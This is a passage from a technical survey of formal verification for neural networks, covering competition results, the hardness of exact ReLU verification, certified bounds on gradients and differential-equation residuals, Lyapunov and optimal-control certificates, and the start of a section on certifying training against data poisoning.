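The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds and optimised slopes with branch and bound, and solved 94% of the properties. It also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck, a new verifier, over two months. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

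SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits a region, so its results give a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because some benchmarks leave out the easy cases. For example, the designers of one vision benchmark removed properties that a CROWN-like method could easily prove, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

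The high success rate also depends on which problems people submit. One 2026 benchmark uses image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easier to verify. Before the competition, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. Two of the networks classify small photographs, and the properties allow every pixel to change by up to 2/255 of its full range:

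| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wide network appears less robust than the standard one, but its timeouts leave this undecided. If all the timed-out properties were true, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of the images and the standard network on 72.6%.

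### Why exact verification is hard

Some timeouts are unavoidable unless P = NP, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. We can show this by encoding 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause gives three conditions and at least one must hold. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. For values of 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of one such neuron per clause. Then y₁ ≥ 1 exactly when every clause holds.

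A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output must rule these out. For x in [0, 1], the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The second output, y₂, is the sum of this expression over all the variables. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so a verifier that could always decide this quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. The competition includes 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables, partly because their correct answers are known in advance, which makes them useful for detecting faulty verifiers. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) extends the hardness result to networks whose parameters contain random noise.

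NP-hardness doesn't establish how fast the running time must grow. To bound that growth, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables n. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, with a proof formalised in Lean. OpenAI's algorithm runs in roughly exp(n/√log n) time, as Aaronson (2026) noted in *Podcast about the Topic*.

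This removed the support for some precise results about networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a positive output. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and an N-bit description, a known algorithm takes about N^((ℓ−1)d) steps. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm could have an exponent that grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)². The derivation of this bound is valid, but the hypothesis is false, so a much faster algorithm may exist. The NP-hardness proof doesn't use the hypothesis, so it still stands.

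The refutation doesn't make today's verifiers faster. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, even the better of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every assignment when the input has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input a computer can store.

### The backward pass as a second network

To extend these methods to gradients, we can write reverse-mode AD as a graph of operations and bound that graph too. For a ReLU network, each step of the backward pass has the form

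Jᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁ · Δᵢ · Wᵢ.

Here Wᵢ contains the weights of layer i, and Jᵢ₊₁ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to that layer's outputs. The diagonal matrix Δᵢ has one entry δ per neuron, which is 1 if the neuron's input is positive and 0 if it is negative. At the kink, where the input is 0, δ can be any value in [0, 1]. The calculation starts with the last layer's weights and ends with J₁, the derivatives with respect to the network's inputs. The range of each neuron's input, computed from the original network, determines whether δ is 0, 1 or uncertain.

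In the running example, the derivative is 2δ₁ − δ₂. Since x is positive, δ₁ = 1. The sign of x − 1 is uncertain, so δ₂ lies in [0, 1] and the derivative lies in [1, 2]. The output therefore increases throughout the region, and 2 is a local Lipschitz constant.

Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a worse constant, 3. The norm here is the largest row sum of absolute weights, which is 1 for the hidden layer and 2 + |−1| = 3 for the output layer. Taking absolute values discards the sign of the second neuron's contribution, even though that neuron can only reduce the slope. Splitting the region at x = 1 gives the exact slopes, 2 on the left and 1 on the right. The Lipschitz constant for the whole region is still 2 because the slope on the left is 2.

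*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that estimating a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Practical methods therefore compute an upper bound rather than the exact constant.

### Tighter bounds on the backward pass

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, were the first to apply linear bounds to this backward graph. The difficult operation is the product J·δ, where J is a derivative from a later layer, with range [L, U], and δ is uncertain. If J is never negative, then 0 ≤ J·δ ≤ J, and both sides are already linear. If J can have either sign, then

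min(J, 0) ≤ J·δ ≤ max(J, 0).

The right side is ReLU(J) and the left side is −ReLU(−J), so the verifier can reuse the upper line for an uncertain ReLU. For J in [−1.5, 1.5] the result is

0.5J − 0.75 ≤ J·δ ≤ 0.5J + 0.75.

Shi and colleagues proved that no other linear bounds are tighter. They also showed that an earlier algorithm, RecurJac, is equivalent to their method except that it uses the constants −1.5 and 1.5 here. The slopes matter when J reaches the input by more than one path. For example, if another path contributes −0.5J, the sloped lines bound the total within [−0.75, 0.75], which is exact, while the constants give [−2.25, 2.25].

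The last step of the graph computes the norm of J₁, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The method bounds each absolute value from above by a line in the same way.

If time allows, branch and bound tightens the result by setting one uncertain δ to 0 in one case and to 1 in the other. Shi and colleagues leave the other neurons' ranges unchanged after a split, which limits the gain. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the derivative is δ₁ + δ₂, and splitting both neurons produces four cases. In one case, both neurons are active and the slope is 2. No input produces this case, but an analysis that keeps the old ranges cannot exclude it. Splitting the input at 0 would exclude it and give the true slope, 1.

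### How tight the gradient bounds are

Shi and colleagues could check their bounds on very small networks against LipMIP, an exact method that encodes the problem as a mixed-integer program. For a network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, LipMIP found a Lipschitz constant of 12.13 in 16 seconds, while Shi and colleagues' method gave 12.28 in 7 seconds without splitting. With 64 neurons per layer, LipMIP had only reached an upper bound of 102.64 at its 1,000-second time limit. Their method gave 17.45 in 6 seconds without splitting and 16.30 in 14 seconds with it.

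For image classifiers, they averaged the constants over 100 test images. The datasets are MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes:

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 397 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 5,459 |
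| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | not run |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | not run |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | not run |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | not run |

About a minute of splitting reduced the bound by 42% on the fully connected network but by less than 0.3% on the convolutional one. Shi and colleagues skipped splitting on the larger networks to save time. A single pass took 137 seconds on the larger TinyImageNet network.

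Like DeepJ's bounds, these constants are too large to prove much about robustness. If the correct class leads by 10 points, a constant of 1,049,448 for each score guarantees that the classification won't change only when pixel changes are below about 1/800 of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Bounding the outputs directly, as the competition tools do, is usually better for robustness.

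The derivative bounds are more useful for proving monotonicity. Shi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts income from the Adult census data. For each of 100 people, they varied one input over its whole range in the dataset and kept the others fixed. Their method proved that the score for high income rises with weekly working hours for 98 people, with education for 58 and with age for 40. RecurJac proved the same for 95, 55 and 32 people, respectively. These success rates are not comparable with those in the Pasado study, which let five inputs vary together over shorter ranges.

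### Work since 2022

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes Shi and colleagues' Lipschitz bounds as nearly as tight as those from mixed-integer programming. The evidence comes from tiny networks, since nobody knows the exact Lipschitz constants of the large ones. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* works through a network layer by layer and uses the input region to narrow the possible slopes of each neuron. One version uses a closed-form expression for every layer, which avoids the computationally demanding optimisation problems that similar methods must solve.

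*Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* uses splitting to compute integrals rather than to prove a property. A verifier can discard a part of the region once it has proved the property there, but computing an average or an integral requires keeping every part and adding up the results. The method, AdaQuad, computes lower and upper bounds for a network's values and its first and second derivatives on each box, then splits the boxes that contribute most to the uncertainty. The gap between the lower and upper bounds on the integral provably shrinks towards 0. The experiments cover only one and two input dimensions.

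A verifier can also prove monotonicity without derivatives, by comparing two runs of the same network and showing that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. Until 2026, the competition's standard format for properties, VNN-LIB, could not express statements about several runs. Version 2.0 can, and Ladner and colleagues list 50 such monotonicity problems for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Unlike a derivative bound, this kind of proof doesn't limit how fast the output changes.

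### Program analysers and network verifiers compared

General program analysers such as DeepJ accept code that most network verifiers do not, including branches and divisions. In each pass, DeepJ bounds a score's derivative with respect to one quantity, such as a rotation angle. Shi and colleagues' method works backwards and bounds the derivatives with respect to all the pixels together. Shi and colleagues call this the main difference from DeepJ, but they did not test the two methods on the same problem.

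Network verifiers work at a larger scale than DeepJ and make better use of splitting. DeepJ cuts a parameter's range into equal pieces, while α,β-CROWN searches for the neuron or input that is most useful to split and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, although some of the properties to be verified for it allow only a single pixel to change.

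The two approaches also overlap. PyRAT, which placed third in the competition, is an abstract interpreter based on zonotopes, and the library behind α,β-CROWN accepts general graphs of operations, including sines and cosines. The verifiers mostly lack support for programs whose sequence of operations depends on the data. In a learned database index, for example, networks are arranged in a tree, and one network's prediction determines which network runs next. Kaulen and colleagues report that the designers of a benchmark replaced this tree with a single larger network because verifiers could not handle the choice. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the original index.

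### Networks inside larger programs

Rewriting the surrounding code as extra layers often preserves the program's meaning. In one competition benchmark, a network predicts settings for an electrical grid, and extra layers compute how far the predictions violate the laws of power flow. A bound on the new output is therefore a bound on the violation. Another benchmark adds the equations of motion to a network that certifies the safety of a controller. A third, for a small flying robot called a quadrotor, instead uses a ReLU network trained to imitate the equations of motion. A proof about this system applies to the real equations only if someone also bounds the error of the imitation.

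The alternative is to analyse the network and the surrounding code separately and pass bounds between them, in which case the form of the bounds affects the precision of the result. Suppose a program uses the running example as a controller and updates its state by x ← x − 0.5y, starting with x in [0.5, 1.5]. If the verifier returns only the exact range of y, [1, 2.5], interval arithmetic puts the new state in [−0.75, 1]. If it returns the lines 1.5x + 0.25 ≤ y ≤ x + 1, the new state lies between 0.5x − 0.5 and 0.25x − 0.125, and therefore in [−0.25, 0.25]. The true range is [0, 0.25]. The lines give a tighter range because they preserve information about how y depends on x.

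Derivative bounds can also be loose when the code and the network are analyzed separately. Suppose the code computes x = t² + 0.5 for t in [0, 1] and passes x to the same network. The code's derivative, 2t, lies in [0, 2] and the network's lies in [1, 2], so the chain rule bounds the whole program's derivative within [0, 4]. The true maximum is about 2.83, because the network's slope is 2 only when x ≤ 1, which requires t ≤ 0.71. Splitting the network's input at x = 1 isn't enough to tighten the bound. Where x ≤ 1, the network's slope is 2, so the product still reaches 4 if the code's slope is still bounded by [0, 2]. The analysis of the code must also use x ≤ 1 to restrict t.

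*Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, 2025) presents Vehicle, a tool for combining a network verifier with other proof software. Slides from the talk at the Topos Institute use the example of a car that must stay on the road. The proof uses induction over time, and its only assumption about the network is that, for inputs x and y between −3.25 and 3.25, the output is within 1.25 of y − 2x. A verifier can prove this property without any information about the car. As in the state update above, the property relates the output to the inputs. A fixed output range would be far weaker, since y − 2x varies between −9.75 and 9.75. Daggitt reports that verifiers can now prove such linear properties for small and medium-sized networks, but that connecting verifiers to other reasoning tools has been harder than expected.

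## Certifying networks that solve differential equations or prove stability

Some networks have to satisfy a differential equation, so a proof about them must bound their derivatives as well as their output. Researchers usually train these networks as fast substitutes for simulations. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how a pollutant spreads through groundwater. A classical solver takes about 60 seconds on this equation, compared with 0.003 seconds for a trained network.

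A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a time t and a position x and returns u(t, x), an estimate of the solution there. AD supplies the derivatives of u, so the training code can compute the equation's residual at any point. The code chooses sample points and adjusts the network's parameters until the squared residual is small at those points and u roughly matches the known initial and boundary values.

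Training doesn't control the residual between sample points. Eiras and colleagues checked a published network for the groundwater equation at 10,000 random points and found a largest squared residual of 0.0011, but at a million random points the largest was 21.09. A sample of 10,000 random points misses a peak that covers one hundred-thousandth of the domain about 90% of the time, so a certificate has to bound the residual at every point.

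Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, shows what such a bound involves:

u_t + u·u_x − ν·u_xx = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, u_t is its rate of change over time, u_x and u_xx are its first and second derivatives in space, and ν is the viscosity. Suppose that on some small region a verifier has proved that u lies in [0.9, 1.1], u_t in [−0.2, 0], u_x in [0.1, 0.2] and u_xx in [−1, 1], and that ν = 0.01. The product u·u_x then lies in [0.09, 0.22], and the residual lies in

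[−0.2, 0] + [0.09, 0.22] − [−0.01, 0.01] = [−0.12, 0.23].

The true range may be much narrower, because the derivatives of one function depend on each other. For example, if u is a wave moving right at speed 1, then u_t = −u_x, and the first two terms add up to (u − 1)·u_x, which lies in [−0.02, 0.02]. The residual then lies in [−0.03, 0.03].

### Bounding the residual with ∂-CROWN

∂-CROWN, the method of Eiras and colleagues, keeps track of such dependence with linear bounds. It extends CROWN, which bounds each neuron between two lines, to first and second derivatives. Let y = W·z_prev + b be the input to a layer and z = σ(y) its output, where σ is a smooth function such as tanh. With primes for derivatives with respect to one chosen input, the chain rule gives, neuron by neuron,

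z′ = σ′(y)·(W·z_prev′)

z″ = σ″(y)·(W·z_prev′)² + σ′(y)·(W·z_prev″).

CROWN has already bounded y between two linear functions of t and x. ∂-CROWN encloses σ′ and σ″ between lines over the range of y, then substitutes CROWN's linear bounds for y. Doing this at every layer makes the computation needed for a derivative bound proportional to the number of layers L. Carrying every relaxation back to the network's input would make it grow with L².

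The residual also contains products such as u·u_x. For these the method uses McCormick envelopes, which follow from multiplying two quantities of known sign. In the example, 1.1 − u and u_x − 0.1 are both nonnegative, so their product is too, and rearranging gives

u·u_x ≤ 1.1·u_x + 0.1·u − 0.11.

For the travelling wave, adding u_t = −u_x leaves 0.1·u_x + 0.1·u − 0.11, which is at most 0.02. The envelope therefore gives the exact upper limit that interval arithmetic did not find.

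Over a whole domain these bounds are still very loose, so ∂-CROWN splits it. At each step it picks the piece where the certified bounds lie furthest from the values found by sampling, and cuts that piece into four. Eiras and colleagues used two million splits for each residual. Their networks had five to eight hidden layers, and two of them came from the 2019 paper that introduced PINNs. The table gives the largest squared residual, with times on a ten-core laptop:

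| Equation | 10,000 samples | A million samples | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.00555 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion-sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The bounds are within 1.2% of the sampled maximum for the last two equations and about six to seven times larger for the first two. Checking the initial and boundary conditions took minutes instead of days, since most of those checks involve only the network's output.

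Most of the running time goes to splitting. After 10,000 seconds on Burgers' equation, ∂-CROWN's bound on the squared residual was still 13. In the same time, full back-substitution reached 178 and the plain interval method reached 2,780, even though the interval method made about 40 times as many splits as ∂-CROWN.

### From a small residual to a small error

Users of a PINN care about how far it is from the true solution, but the residual is only indirect evidence of that distance. The squared residual of the Allen–Cahn network above reaches nearly 11, yet the network's average error against a numerical solution is only 0.008. Eiras and colleagues compared Burgers networks from different stages of training and found that the largest residual and the largest error tended to fall together, but they did not prove a link.

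*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons et al., 2026) shows that a candidate solution can be far from the true one even when its residual is 0 at every sample point. The paper's counterexample works even for the equation u′ = 0 with u(0) = 0, whose solution is 0 everywhere. The residual is sampled at 11 evenly spaced points on [0, 1]. The candidate's slope is 1 except within about 0.001 of each sample point, where it dips to reach 0 at the point itself. The residual is therefore 0 at all 11 points, but the candidate rises to 0.99 by the end of the interval. Adding sample points doesn't help, because a network could form narrower notches in the slope.

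The notches are possible only if the slope can change arbitrarily fast. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that if all the candidates belong to a compact set of functions, which rules out ever steeper oscillation, they approach the true solution as the residual tends to zero. They suggest enforcing this during training by penalizing any Lipschitz constant above a preset limit. For a differential equation, the limit has to apply to the derivatives that appear in the equation. In the example, u has Lipschitz constant 1, but u′ changes at a rate of about 1,000.

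That theorem concerns a sequence of networks. A guarantee for one particular network needs a stability estimate, an inequality of the form

largest error ≤ C₀ · (largest residual),

where C₀ depends on the equation and the domain but not on the network. Poisson's equation −u″ = a on [0, 1], with u = 0 at both ends, has a simple one. If a candidate leaves a residual r, its error e satisfies −e″ = r. Among all residuals of size at most R, the constant R does the most damage. It gives e = R·x(1 − x)/2, which peaks at R/8, so C₀ = 1/8. If the candidate also misses the boundary values, one adds the largest boundary error.

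Other equations have much larger constants. For u′ = 10u on the interval from 0 to 1, a constant residual R grows into an error of R·(e¹⁰ − 1)/10, about 2,200 times R. For u′ = −u, the error never exceeds R.

A certified residual avoids the sampling problem because the bound R covers every point. Mukherjee and colleagues derived constants for several types of equation and certified the residuals with existing tools, including the library behind α,β-CROWN. The method doesn't need the true solution. They used it, or an accurate numerical substitute, only afterwards to check how tight the guarantees were.

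### Average errors and higher derivatives

The largest residual can be a poor measure if it occurs in a tiny region. An alternative is the L² norm, the square root of the integral of the square, for which many equations have well-known energy estimates. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, worked out explicit constants for the heat and wave equations. For the heat equation with conductivity κ on an interval of length 1, with the boundary values met exactly, their proof gives

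error at any time ≤ initial error + (residual over space and time) / (π√κ),

with every quantity measured in the L² norm. The factor in front of the residual is 0.32 for κ = 1 and 3.2 for κ = 0.01. Weak conduction damps errors slowly, so they have more time to accumulate.

Haugen and colleagues bound the integral of the squared residual by cutting the domain into boxes and replacing the residual in each box with its tangent plane at the centre. The integral of the plane's square has an exact formula, and a bound on the residual's second derivatives limits the approximation error. Halving the width of the boxes makes the bound's excess over the true integral about four times smaller. The residual of the heat equation contains second derivatives of the network, so its second derivatives require the network's fourth derivatives. The chain rule for one neuron has two terms at second order but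 15 at fourth order, and Haugen and colleagues give an algorithm that bounds derivatives of any order layer by layer.

Haugen and colleagues also explain why the check has to come after training. A theorem may prove that an accurate network exists, but for some optimisation problems no algorithm can find a solution beyond a certain accuracy. One can instead certify the networks that training produces, one after another, until one passes. The researchers prove that their bounds shrink to the true norms as the boxes shrink, so a network will eventually pass if the networks and their derivatives converge closely enough to the solution and its derivatives. Such bounds may also be useful in mathematics. A 2026 study of the Euler equations of fluid flow used a PINN to compute a candidate solution that blows up, then approximated it with splines to bound the residual. Haugen and colleagues suggest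 that bounding the network's derivatives directly could simplify this step.

The AdaQuad method from *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* can also bound such integrals, as well as Sobolev norms, which combine the size of a function with the sizes of its derivatives. Each round selects boxes that together account for at least a fraction θ of the total gap between the upper and lower bounds, then splits them finely enough to reduce their combined gap to at most ρ times its previous value. The total gap therefore shrinks to at most 1 − θ(1 − ρ) times its previous value. With θ = ρ = 1/2, ten rounds remove at least 94% of the gap.

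### Networks that map one function to another

A PINN solves one instance of an equation, whereas a neural operator can solve many because it takes a function as input, such as the heating pattern on a plate, and returns the whole solution. In practice, the network receives the function's values on a grid, so ordinary verifiers prove facts only about the grid points.

*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) gives an example of an input change that sampling on a grid misses. The input is sin(2πx), sampled at eight points, and the change adds the ripple 0.1·(1 − cos(16πx)). The ripple is 0 at all eight points, so the samples stay the same, but its average is 0.1. The operator in the example keeps the average of its input, halves the slowest wave and removes all faster ones, including the ripple's oscillation. The ripple therefore raises the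 output by 0.1 everywhere, but a verifier that works on the grid reports no change.

One method for certifying neural operators propagates upper and lower bound functions that hold at every position. Fourier neural operators, the most common type, have layers that contain integrals over the whole domain, so the method proves a limit on the error of each numerical integral. When the input function could vary slightly, the method's best bounds on the output were 1.4 to 7.5 times as wide as the range found by sampling, depending on the equation.

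Hsiang and colleagues certify a residual by fixing the input function and dividing the domain into tens or hundreds of millions of cells. They use interval arithmetic to bound the output and its derivatives on each cell, up to fourth order if the equation includes them. For second-order equations, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the residual was always below 0.004, and no run took more than ten minutes on one graphics processor. These networks had only one or two Fourier layers, so the times aren't directly comparable with ∂-CROWN's.

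Stability estimates then turn the residual bounds into bounds on the error. The table sets these beside the errors that Mukherjee and colleagues and Hsiang and colleagues measured against a reference solution:

| Equation | Source | Certified error bound | Measured error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity, 2D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0155 | 0.0106 | 1.5 |
| Wave, 1D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.000465 | 0.000251 | 1.9 |
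| Allen–Cahn, 1D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0409 | 0.0219 | 1.9 |
| Poisson, 2D | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.00403 | 0.00180 | 2.2 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, stiffest case | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.232 | 0.00122 | 190 |
| Poisson, 1D | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.0162 | 0.00311 | 5.2 |
| Poisson, 2D | Hsiang and colleagues | 0.372 | 0.00491 | 76 |
| Burgers | Hsiang and colleagues | 1.02 | 0.00237 | 430 |
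| Helmholtz | Hsiang and colleagues | 18.0 | 0.00070 | 26,000 |

Some of these guarantees are good enough to use. The Allen–Cahn result is for a milder version of the equation than ∂-CROWN's, with a hundred times more diffusion and a weaker reaction term, so the two results are not directly comparable, even though the first looks far better.

The factor C₀ is 1/8 in both two-dimensional Poisson rows, yet one bound is 2.2 times the measured error and the other is 76 times. The difference must come from the shape of the residual. A constant residual is the worst case, while the positive and negative parts of an oscillating residual largely cancel. In one dimension, for example, a residual of 2.9·sin(8πx) produces an error of only 0.0046, but the estimate gives a bound of 0.36, and a sharper bound on the residual wouldn't narrow that gap.

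The Helmholtz equation describes vibration at a fixed frequency. Hsiang and colleagues chose a case close to resonance, where a small push at a particular frequency produces a large response, so the error bound is 64 times the residual bound. The network's actual error was tiny, so its residual apparently contained little of that frequency.

A certified residual can show that a model is failing even when no useful error bound exists. Hsiang and colleagues applied an operator 25 times in a row to the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system with a fourth derivative. The certified residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 around steps 9 to 11. The upper and lower bounds on the largest residual stayed within 4% of each other throughout, so the jump reflected a real failure of the model, not loose bounds.

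Their largest test used a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. Weather models of this kind have no simple equation to check, so they instead bounded a prediction, the highest temperature forecast anywhere in California at one hour in July 2023. The certified upper bound was 47.24 °C, compared with 47.19 °C at the hottest grid point, and took 3.6 hours to compute. The weather data exist only on a grid, so the proof applies only to one particular smooth function fitted to them.

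### Proving stability with a Lyapunov function

Engineers who design a controller want to prove that the system returns to rest after a disturbance. Let the state x follow x′ = f(x), with rest at x = 0. A Lyapunov function V is a kind of generalised energy that is zero at x = 0, positive everywhere else in the region, and decreasing along every path of the system. By the chain rule, V changes along a path at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), so checking that V decreases means bounding the product of a gradient and the known dynamics.

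Take a damped oscillator with x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂. The obvious candidate x₁² + x₂² fails, because its rate of change is −2x₂², which is 0 whenever x₂ = 0. The function V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² works, since

∇V·f = (3x₁ + x₂)·x₂ + (x₁ + 2x₂)·(−x₁ − x₂) = −x₁² − x₂².

If V were a network, a verifier would have only ranges for the gradient. On the box with x₁ in [0.5, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.2], the two gradient components lie in [1.6, 2.0] and [0.7, 1.0]. Interval arithmetic bounds V's rate of change by [−0.64, −0.02]. This interval is wider than the true range of [−0.40, −0.26], but it contains only negative values, so V decreases throughout the box.

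One way to find V is to choose a positive function ω, such as x₁² + x₂², and solve the Lyapunov equation ∇V·f = −ω. A network N that solves it approximately leaves the residual r = ∇N·f + ω. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, proved that if N(0) = 0 and

|r(x)| ≤ ε·ω(x) throughout the region, for some ε below 1,

then N differs from the true V by at most a fraction ε of V. The theorem assumes that every path starting in the region stays there and ends at rest. The proof follows one such path. The true V(x) is the total of ω along the path from x, and the error V(x) − N(x) is the total of r. If r never exceeds ε·ω in size, its total can't exceed ε·V(x).

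The condition has to be relative to ω. A path takes infinitely long to come to rest, so an ordinary bound |r| ≤ δ allows infinite error, however small δ is. Liu gives the example x′ = −x with a residual proportional to 1/|log|x||. This residual tends to 0 at the origin, but along a path it falls only like 1/t, so its integral over time diverges.

Under the same assumptions, the one-sided condition r ≤ ε·ω is enough to show that N is itself a Lyapunov function. It gives ∇N·f ≤ −(1 − ε)·ω, so N decreases along every path. It also gives N ≥ (1 − ε)·V, which makes N positive away from the origin, so positivity needs no separate check.

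The condition is hard to verify near the origin, where both sides vanish. In the oscillator example, on the box where x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic bounds the rate of change by [−0.1, 0.1]. A smaller box around the origin has the same problem on a smaller scale. Liu avoids this by subtracting a linear function from N so that r and its gradient are exactly 0 at the origin. If the matrix of second derivatives of r has norm at most 2ε within a small ball around the origin, Taylor's theorem gives |r| ≤ ε·(x₁² + x₂²) there. Checking the second derivatives of r requires third derivatives of N, because r contains first derivatives of N. Outside the ball, the verifier checks the original inequality directly.

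### Controllers that are nearly optimal

A similar argument applies when the goal is to control a system at the lowest cost. Let x′ = f(x) + g(x)·u, where u is now the control, and let the running cost be Q(x) + R·u², with R a positive weight. The value function V*(x) is the lowest total future cost from state x. It satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation: under the best control, the running cost exactly equals the rate at which V* falls. For a single state and a single control, this becomes

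Q + V′·f − (g·V′)² / (4R) = 0.

Liu proved that, under some regularity conditions, an approximate solution N with a residual of at most ε·Q differs from the optimal cost V* by at most ε·V*. The cost of the controller derived from N then exceeds V* by at most (2ε/(1 − ε))·V*.

For x′ = u with Q = x² and R = 1, the exact solution is V* = x², and the best control is u = −x. The approximation N = 1.1x² has residual x² − 1.21x² = −0.21x², so ε = 0.21. N differs from V* by 10%, within the guaranteed 21%. The controller derived from N, u = −1.1x, has a cost about 0.5% above the optimum, while the theorem guarantees only that the excess is at most 53%. The guarantee becomes useful when ε is small.

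In the tests it was very small. Liu trained networks with one hidden layer for two versions of an inverted pendulum, with the angle and angular velocity both in [−1, 1], and used α,β-CROWN to find the smallest ε that it could prove:

| Hidden neurons | ε, Lyapunov | Time | ε, HJB | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 23 s | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 27 s |
| 200 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 s | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 28 s |
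| 400 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 120 s | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 132 s |
| 800 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 487 s | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 654 s |

For the network with 400 neurons, the HJB result guarantees that the controller's cost is at most 0.044% above the optimal cost. The larger networks were harder to verify, but they mostly gave smaller values of ε because they solved the equations more accurately.

### Where the bounds become too loose

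Every residual certificate with reported numbers above is for a problem with one or two input variables, counting time. For Burgers' equation, Hsiang and colleagues used a grid of 16,384 × 4,096 cells, or about 67 million. Adding a second space dimension at the same resolution would raise that to about a trillion. Adaptive splitting needs fewer pieces, but Eiras and colleagues still needed days for two variables. Liu describes higher dimensions as an open challenge for the pendulum method too.

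Higher derivatives affect the bounds much as extra layers do. Eiras and colleagues point out that the computation graph for a residual is a deeper version of the original network and deepens with each order of derivative. The fourth-order Kuramoto–Sivashinsky bounds stayed tight partly because that operator had a single layer and its input was fixed at each step.

Hsiang and colleagues didn't attempt a robustness proof for the eight-layer weather model because their bounds loosen exponentially with depth when the input function is uncertain. For chaotic equations, the stability constants also grow exponentially with time, so even a nearly exact residual bound gives no useful limit on the error after a long simulation.

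## Verifying the outcome of gradient-based training

The proofs so far assume that a network's parameters are fixed. Those parameters depend on training data, some of which may be wrong or may later have to be deleted at someone's request. The problem is to determine which models training could have produced if a few records had been changed, removed or replaced, and whether those models would still give the same answers.

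Nobody can check this by retraining on every possible dataset. With 100 training records and two possible labels, there are about 79 million ways to flip up to five labels, and each would need its own training run. If the features can change too, the number of datasets is infinite.

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) instead runs the training procedure once, keeping a set of all the parameter values that any permitted dataset could have produced so far. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) developed the method for data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) applied it to privacy. In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues combined the two and added ways to compute tighter sets.

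### One update on a box of parameters

The fastest version of AGT stores an interval [θ_L, θ_U] for each parameter, so the reachable set is a box. It starts as a single point, the initial parameters. Each update then takes four steps:

1. The forward pass bounds the network's output for every record in the batch. The weights are now intervals as well, unlike in ordinary verification.
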